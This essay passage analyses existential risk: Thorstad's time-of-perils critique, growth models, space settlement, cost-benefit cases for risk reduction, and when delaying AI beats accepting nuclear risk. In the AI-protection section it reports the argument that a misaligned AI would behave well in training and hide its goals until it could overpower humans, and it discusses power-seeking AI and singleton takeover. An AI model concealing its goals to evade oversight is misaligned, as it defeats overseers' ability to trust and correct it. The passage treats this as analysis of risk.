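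The paper simulates an economy that grows by 2% a year, with $\gamma = 1.5$ and a present risk of about 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never causing its own extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters so that the risk would peak at that time, so the date of the peak is not a prediction.

The simulated risk also falls slowly. In the long run it declines by 0.4% a year, so it halves about every 170 years. After the peak, it takes roughly 700 years to reach 1% per century and 1,800 years to reach 0.01%, far longer than the two centuries in Thorstad's most favourable case. Surviving this century is still extremely valuable, because the risk is about 14% this century and about 25% in all later centuries combined. If humanity survives this century, it has a three in four chance of never destroying itself.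 In Thorstad's table, a long period of danger leaves almost no chance of survival because the risk stays at 20% until it suddenly drops. A long period of danger is much less of a problem if the risk starts lower and declines gradually.

The simulation also assumes that somebody sets the best policy for the whole world. Thorstad objects that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. Suppose the world consisted of 24 equal countries, each with roughly the United States' share of the population, and each counted only the benefits to itself. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the risk would rise for about 140 years, to nearly 2% a year, before declining, and humanity's chance of survival would fall from 65% to roughly 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can overturn their results.

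The 2024 paper also considers whether faster growth makes humanity safer. If each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, faster growth means fewer years at the dangerous levels. In the paper's simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But if the danger comes from developing each new technology, speed may make no difference, since humanity takes the same risks sooner. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that stagnation isn't safe once any risky technology exists. Nuclear weapons, for example, would still exist if all research stopped tomorrow.

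Wealth alone may do little to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's original model, a commenter called Carl argued that the fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The United States is several times richer than it was in 1950 but still has thousands of nuclear weapons. A country can pay for better safeguards against accidental launches, but it can't disarm safely unless it trusts its rivals to do the same.

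### Settling space

Self-sufficient settlements on other planets would protect humanity from any catastrophe that can destroy only one planet. Sagan concluded that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring. If three planets each had an independent 20% risk of being lost per century, the chance of losing all three in the same century would be 0.8%. As long as one planet survived, its people could resettle the others.

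The protection depends on the planets' risks being independent. Suppose each planet still has a 20% risk, but half of it comes from catastrophes that would strike all the planets together. Three planets would then lower the total risk only to about 10.1%, and even a hundred planets couldn't lower it below 10%.

Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions on different planets are almost perfectly independent, but Thorstad points out that natural risks make up very little of Ord's estimate of a one in six total existential risk this century.

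Distance offers much less protection against AI. Thorstad asks in *High risk, low reward* whether a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth would be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". A radio signal reaches Mars in less than half an hour, so hostile software could attack both planets almost at once. A pathogen would take several months to make the journey, which would give people more time to notice an infection, but Thorstad suspects that anyone who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could also send it to Mars.

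Nuclear war is a stronger reason to settle space. Soot and radiation from a war on Earth would not reach Mars, and missiles would take months to get there. But the settlers would need to stay out of the war and survive without supplies from Earth, and some writers think that settling space would itself cause military conflict. Even complete protection from nuclear war, climate change and natural catastrophes would lower Ord's estimate of total risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with the 13 points he attributes to AI and engineered pandemics.

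Settlements around other stars would be safer because no danger could reach them faster than light, which might give them years to prepare. But building them would take thousands of years, and at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving the first thousand. Space settlement could therefore help explain why risk would stay low in the distant future, but it is a poor reason to expect the present danger to end soon.

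### Protection by AI

Thorstad left the AI argument out of both papers because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one article. In Bostrom's 2014 version, AI could end the time of perils by placing civilisation under a "singleton", a single entity capable of managing existential risks. In a more modest version, AI would provide better vaccines and ways to verify treaties, while power remained divided among governments.

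Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) traces the expectation of a singleton partly to the assumption that an AI could repeatedly improve itself, getting better at doing so each time. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this assumption of rapid growth lacks support, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers has supplied it. If he is right, one AI system is less likely to pull far ahead of the others. But AI that improved more slowly could still become good at managing risks, so the objection mainly affects how soon the danger would end and who would be in charge afterwards.

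*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) criticises the related claim that humanity should accept greater risks now, such as those from climate change, because superintelligent AI will later solve the problems. The paper concludes that there is too little reason to expect such AI soon enough to justify taking substantial risks. That judgement could change quickly as AI advances. It also leaves open what would happen if such AI arrived, so one can oppose a race to build it and still expect it to make later centuries safe.

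The argument for safety through AI assumes that people can keep permanent control of a system powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways. Shulman and Thornley add that an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to perform well in training and hide those goals until AI systems were strong enough to defeat any human response. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that people could safely put the AI in charge.

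A singleton would also concentrate power to an unprecedented degree and could become a permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe. If, for illustration, a singleton had a 30% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny and otherwise kept the risk at 0.01% per century, the future would be worth about 7,000 centuries, compared with four at a constant 20% risk. With no other way to become safe, humanity should accept the singleton on these numbers, even if tyranny were far more likely. But if ordinary growth and good policy gave a 65% chance of lasting safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a singleton with a 70% chance would be only slightly better for long-run survival, and people would have given up the power to govern themselves.

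Dividing power avoids this danger but leaves more people able to develop new weapons. Nielsen (2024) describes managing dangerous technology as a recurring challenge that also arises in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering. AI that speeds up research could bring several such dangers within a few years. It could also speed up the defences against them, but each defence would have to be ready in time.

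Nuclear weapons would remain a problem even with a well-behaved AI. It could give governments good advice without controlling their missiles. It might also design defences good enough to make the missiles useless, but that could increase the danger at first. Shulman and Thornley mention the possibility that most nuclear risk lies in a future where new technology makes countries doubt that they could retaliate after an attack, which gives them a reason to strike first. The AI argument therefore depends on humanity surviving the period when one side is gaining such an advantage. The timing of AI also matters, because nuclear war remains a danger until it arrives.

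None of these arguments shows that risk will fall to 0.01% per century. Wealth and AI could lower it a great deal, but both depend on rival powers cooperating or on someone being strong enough to act without their cooperation. This seems to justify giving lasting safety a probability above 1 in 100,000, but not assuming it when deciding how to spend money.

### Counting people alive now

A programme can be worth its cost even if risk never falls. Shulman and Thornley show this with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for transport and pollution rules. Their proposed package of measures for the next decade includes new vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for dangerous pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage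 points.

A global catastrophe is defined here as one that kills at least five billion of the world's fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 of 330 million Americans. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at between $7 million and $16.5 million. Even the lowest value gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, and that share is worth about $517 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no value.

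The least certain number is the 0.1 percentage point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that, in a large set of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. They put the decade's risk at about 1.85%, so this is a relative cut of about 5%. The package would still break even at a cut of 0.062 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but such catastrophes have never happened, so nobody has measured how well measures like these prevent them.

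Risk in later centuries hardly affects this calculation. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, preventing a global catastrophe saves the average American roughly 40 years of life. A constant existential risk of 20% per century would reduce that gain by only about 4%, though in the constant-risk model the same risk removes almost all the value of the future. Risk in the next few years matters more to this calculation. If there were a 50% chance that AI would kill everyone soon after the decade ended, saving people from nuclear war would be worth only about half as much.

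Thorstad accepts in *High risk, low reward* that his arguments do little to weaken the case for programmes already justified by their benefits to people alive today. The remaining disagreement is about how much more to spend for the sake of later centuries. Shulman and Thornley expect this extra spending to achieve little, because the best ways of reducing existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and many of the other ways overlap with them.

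For illustration, they suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and that such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halved the first chance would remove half a percentage point, and so would a monitoring system that halved the second. Once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point. The two programmes are substitutes because they act on different steps towards the same catastrophe, whereas cuts in separate fatal risks are complements.

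Refuges where a small group could survive and later rebuild civilisation are an exception. They would save few people alive today, so they would fail the ordinary test even if they greatly improved humanity's chance of recovering. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

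Nuclear work does better under this approach than under one that counts only existential risk, because the benefits include preventing a war that humanity would survive. Shulman and Thornley expect the nuclear part of their package to cost at most $10 billion. At their lowest valuation, it would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk of a war that kills five billion people by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 5% per century implies a risk of about 0.5% for the decade, so a relative cut of 0.3% would be enough. Experts disagree about what these measures would do, but the required reduction is small.

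The foundation faces a higher bar, because it could buy bed nets instead. If $5,000 spent on global health saves a life, $10 billion saves two million. To save as many people worldwide, the nuclear measures would have to cut the decade's risk by 0.04 percentage points, or about 8% of it. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, forecasters expected safeguard reviews alone to cut the risk of a smaller nuclear catastrophe by 10–20%. If $10 billion could buy similar cuts in the risk of full-scale war, nuclear work could save as many people alive today as bed nets would.

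## When AI is a one-off danger and nuclear war a yearly one

The constant-risk model treats both AI and nuclear war as dangers that return every century. But many people expect the danger from AI to come only once, when humanity first builds systems far more capable than people. Nuclear war could happen in any year in which countries have nuclear weapons. If the danger from AI does come only once, the value of reducing nuclear risk depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives.

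### Dangerous steps and dangerous states

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from remaining in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, explains that a state risk accumulates with time. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The size of a step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the step takes. Humanity therefore has a reason to leave a dangerous state early, but no general reason to hurry or delay a dangerous step.

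Nuclear war is a state risk, which continues from year to year. The wiki entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, which comes from a single transition. The two interact because a successful transition to advanced AI might also end the continuing risk of nuclear war.

AI is a one-off danger only if the first well-behaved superintelligent AI ends the danger from later ones. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a future in which computer hardware becomes so cheap that anyone can build a superintelligent AI at home. The danger would then return every year unless an earlier, well-behaved AI could prevent it.

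### The years before AI arrives

Let $\lambda$ be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, $T$ the number of years until advanced AI arrives, and $a$ the risk that its arrival ends humanity's future. Assume for now that if humanity survives the arrival, AI puts an end to the nuclear danger and every other one. The chance of getting through $T$ years without a nuclear catastrophe is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so

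$$S = e^{-\lambda T}(1-a).$$

For illustration, let $\lambda$ be 0.1% a year and $a$ be 20%. Over fifty years the nuclear risk is 4.9%, almost the same as in the running example. The table shows the effect of a programme that halves the yearly nuclear risk until AI arrives.

| Years until AI arrives | Survival without the programme | Survival with the programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.1% | 78.0% | 1.93 points |
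| 10 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 0.40 points |

The AI risk reduces the programme's value by a fifth, whether AI arrives in ten years or fifty. Arrival in ten years instead of fifty reduces it by about four-fifths, because a nuclear war has far fewer years in which to happen first. The programme would add 1.20 points if AI arrived in fifty years with a 50% chance of ending humanity's future, but only 0.50 if AI arrived in ten years and were certain to be safe.

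Ord estimates the risk from nuclear war at 0.1% per century, not per year. With his estimate, all these gains would be about a hundred times smaller, but the ratio between the gains for the two dates would hardly change.

The comparison assumes that the programme lasts until AI arrives. If it halves the nuclear risk for only the next ten years, it adds 0.38 points when AI is fifty years away and 0.40 when AI is ten years away. Safeguards that a government can introduce next year and that would lapse within a decade are therefore worth about as much if AI arrives early. Early arrival does reduce the value of slow work, such as a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate and then halves the risk. The treaty would add 1.54 points if AI were fifty years away and nothing if AI were ten years away.

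The yearly risk of nuclear war may also change over time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that systems close to human-level general intelligence could raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. Suppose AI is ten years away and the nuclear risk is 0.1% a year for the first five years, then 1% a year for the last five. Halving the risk in every year would add 2.11 points, more than in the fifty-year case. An early arrival of AI makes work on nuclear risk less valuable only if it reduces the total nuclear risk beforehand, and a short but tense race to build AI might not reduce it.

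AI safety work, in turn, loses some value because a nuclear catastrophe might happen before AI arrives. If safety research cuts the AI risk by one percentage point, the chance of survival rises by $e^{-\lambda T}$ percentage points, which is 0.95 if AI is fifty years away and 0.99 if it is ten years away. This small discount shrinks if AI arrives sooner, but researchers would then also have less time to achieve the cut.

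The foundation can use the model to compare work on nuclear risk with work on AI risk. With fifty years to go, halving the yearly nuclear risk raises the chance of survival as much as cutting the AI risk by 2.0 percentage points. With ten years to go, it is equivalent to cutting the AI risk by 0.4 percentage points.

### When delaying AI pays

So far the arrival date has been fixed. Suppose instead that developers can postpone AI by a year and that the extra year of safety research cuts the AI risk by $\Delta$. The delay also exposes humanity to another year of nuclear risk. It raises the chance of survival if

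$$\Delta > \lambda(1-a).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1% × 0.8, or 0.08 percentage points. If humanity is about to launch its first advanced AI in 10,000 possible futures, waiting a year loses ten of them to nuclear war, but AI would have ended two of those ten anyway. The delay loses eight futures that would otherwise have survived, so safety research during that year has to save more than eight to make waiting worthwhile. This threshold is the same however many years humanity has already waited.

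How long developers should delay depends on how quickly safety improves. If the AI risk falls by a fraction $k$ of its value each year, they should wait until it reaches about $\lambda/(\lambda+k)$. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait about thirty years, until it is just under 1%. If it falls by 1% a year, they should wait almost eighty years, until it is about 9%. If it falls by less than 0.4% a year, they should launch immediately.

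McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. From Ord's estimates, McAleese put the state risks, including nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, at about 0.003% a year. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, delaying superintelligent AI would clearly be worth it, and humanity could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up.

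The break-even condition makes the case for delay slightly stronger, since half of the futures lost to other dangers would have been lost to AI anyway. On McAleese's numbers, a year's research has to cut the AI risk by only about 0.0015 points, so delay would still be worthwhile if the guess of one point a year were several hundred times too high. With the illustrative nuclear risk of 0.1% a year, the required cut is 0.05 points, and the guess could be almost twenty times too high. There would be little reason to use the full thousand years, however, because at one point a year the AI risk would reach zero after fifty.

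The harder part of McAleese's argument concerns other new technologies. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other dangers that humans create, some of them unforeseen, give a combined risk of about 8% this century. If that risk is spread evenly over the century and added to McAleese's state risks, the required cut in AI risk rises to only about 0.04 percentage points a year. But these dangers may also be step risks. Suppose a single new technology carries the whole 8% risk on the day it appears, and a well-behaved AI could have removed that risk. Launching AI first then gives a 50% chance of survival. If the other technology comes first, the AI risk has to fall from 50% to below 45.7% to make up for it, which would take more than four years at McAleese's rate.

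A delay of one year could therefore be harmful if it let the other technology arrive first, while a delay of ten years would be worth it. McAleese prefers slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. This avoids the choice between the two orders of arrival, but requires governments to control several technologies at once.

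### What the extra time is for

The case for delaying AI depends on safety improving during the delay. If researchers can learn how to make advanced AI safe only by studying advanced AI, a pause that begins too early achieves little and still adds nuclear risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves over time at a fixed pace, however fast technology grows. The risk at time $t$ is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor of $(1+t)^{-2}$. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity may survive forever. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Their usual result, that faster progress is safer, holds when everything that affects the risk speeds up together.

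Progress in AI safety research probably depends on both how much time passes and how advanced the technology is. Bostrom expects moderate progress before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a burst of very rapid progress once researchers have the system to test. The burst might last weeks or months. Progress would then be fairly fast for about a year, slower for several years and very slow for a long time after that. If he is right, he argues, the best time for a pause is after developers have built a system but before they deploy it widely.

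*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a developer with a 12-month lead who spends all of it on a pause and moves research computing power to safety, so that safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Delaying the pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained early would have lost its value by then. Otherwise, the developer gives up protection against the earlier dangers without gaining anything. But the comparison excludes learning that depends only on the passage of time, which is part of the argument for starting early.

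A late pause might also fall in the years when nuclear war is most likely. If the nuclear risk has risen to 1% a year by then, a year's delay has to cut the AI risk by 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, ten times as much as before. A short pause could still be justified if researchers make the rapid progress Bostrom expects, but a long one would be harder to justify because the required cut stays high after the easy safety gains have run out.

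### Counting deaths from old age

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks which date gives people alive today the longest and best lives, a different question from McAleese's. He explains in the forum version that he originally planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk as well, but left that for future work.

For people alive today, ordinary death matters far more than nuclear extinction. Bostrom assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would cure ageing. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below about 97%, since even a 3% chance of survival gives them an average of $0.03 \times 1{,}400 = 42$ years, which is more than 40.

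If they can also wait for safer AI, the calculation resembles the one for nuclear war. The yearly danger is now the 2.5% chance of dying that corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. Write $m_0$ for this rate, $m_1$ for the rate after a successful launch, which is 1 in 1,400, and $r$ for the continuous yearly rate at which the AI risk falls. The best moment to launch is when the AI risk reaches

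$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

The table applies this and the earlier rule to an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| What the decision counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival (illustrative) | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Life expectancy of people alive today | 2.5% | 8 months | 18.6% |

Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends far more on what we count than on the nuclear risk. On McAleese's numbers, a delay improves humanity's chance of survival but slightly lowers the life expectancy of people alive today. For them to break even, a year of research would have to cut a 50% AI risk by about 1.2 percentage points. McAleese guessed one point, but that guess is too rough to show whether they would gain or lose.

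Bostrom's result depends on his assumption about life extension, and he shows that other assumptions can lengthen the delay. If people care less about years in the distant future, the prospect of living 1,400 years gives them less reason to hurry. If other medical advances greatly lowered death rates before superintelligence arrived, they could also wait longer. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65.

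### If AI does not end the nuclear danger

An early arrival of AI makes nuclear work less valuable only if AI then makes nuclear war much less likely. Suppose the nuclear risk after AI arrives is $\mu$ a year. If $\mu$ never falls, humanity can't survive forever, so it is easier to look at survival over the next hundred years:

$$S_{100} = e^{-\lambda T}(1-a)\,e^{-\mu(100-T)}.$$

The next table shows the value of a programme that halves the nuclear risk for the whole century, both before and after AI arrives. The AI risk is again 20%, and the nuclear risk before AI is 0.1% a year.

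| Effect of AI on nuclear risk | AI arrives in 10 years | AI arrives in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ends it | 0.40 points | 1.93 points |
| Leaves it unchanged | 3.71 points | 3.71 points |
| Doubles it | 6.59 points | 5.36 points |

If AI leaves the nuclear risk unchanged, its arrival date doesn't affect the programme's value. If AI makes nuclear war more likely, an early arrival makes the programme more valuable, provided the programme still works in a world with advanced AI. Limits on the number of warheads might still work, but a procedure for checking today's warning systems could become obsolete.

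The case for delay changes too. Over the century, postponing AI by a year pays if

$$\Delta > (\lambda-\mu)(1-a).$$

Nuclear war is a reason to hurry only for someone who expects AI to make it less likely. If AI would leave the nuclear risk unchanged, the right-hand side is zero, and any improvement in AI safety justifies the delay. If AI would double the nuclear risk, a delay is worthwhile even if the AI risk doesn't fall at all.

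### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts of $T$ vary widely, partly because people are forecasting different things. When McAleese wrote in 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. By July 2026, their median date for the first general AI system had moved earlier, to October 2032. They expected "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone, by August 2028.

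The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a much later date in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. Their strict definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The table treats each milestone as if it ended the nuclear danger. The yearly nuclear risk is again 0.1% and the AI risk 20%.

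| Forecast made in 2026 | Median date | Years away | Gain from halving nuclear risk until then | Share of an AI cut that raises survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | 2 | 0.08 points | 99.8% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 6 | 0.24 points | 99.4% |
| Superforecasters, AGI | 2047 | 21 | 0.83 points | 97.9% |
| Experts, AGI | 2050 | 24 | 0.94 points | 97.6% |

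Nuclear work is worth about four times as much if the experts' date is right as it is if the Metaculus date for a general system is right, while the value of each point cut from the AI risk barely changes. For a funder choosing between a lasting nuclear programme and AI safety work, it therefore matters a great deal which forecast is right.

The median dates probably understate the value of nuclear work. The experts gave only an 80% chance that by 2100 most of them would agree that AGI exists. If AI hasn't arrived by 2100, halving the nuclear risk until it does is worth at least 2.8 points, unless the wait lasts thousands of years. Giving that outcome a 20% probability, and assuming AI otherwise arrives in 2050, raises the average gain from 0.94 to about 1.3 points.

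None of the milestones would in itself remove any missiles. An AI that can do office work as well as a professional might come long before one that can prevent war. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, experts estimated how soon superintelligence would follow AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. Their median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. If protection from nuclear war came ten years after the Metaculus date for a general system, halving the nuclear risk until then would be worth 0.63 points instead of 0.24.

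Governments could also change when superintelligence arrives. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay it until 2040 by slowing research and requiring more transparency from AI companies. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2032, and that its arrival would end the nuclear danger. Eight more years of nuclear risk at 0.1% a year would be worth accepting if the delay cut the AI risk from 20% to below about 19.4%. If the delay did not raise the AI risk, it would also more than double the value of halving the nuclear risk, from 0.24 to at least 0.55 percentage points.

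The nuclear risk might rise above 0.1% a year during such a delay. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes an international agreement that leads to conflict because some countries accuse others of cheating. A delay that cut the AI risk from 20% to 15% would still improve humanity's chance of survival as long as the total nuclear risk over the eight years stayed below 5.9%. At 0.1% a year, that total would be 0.8%.
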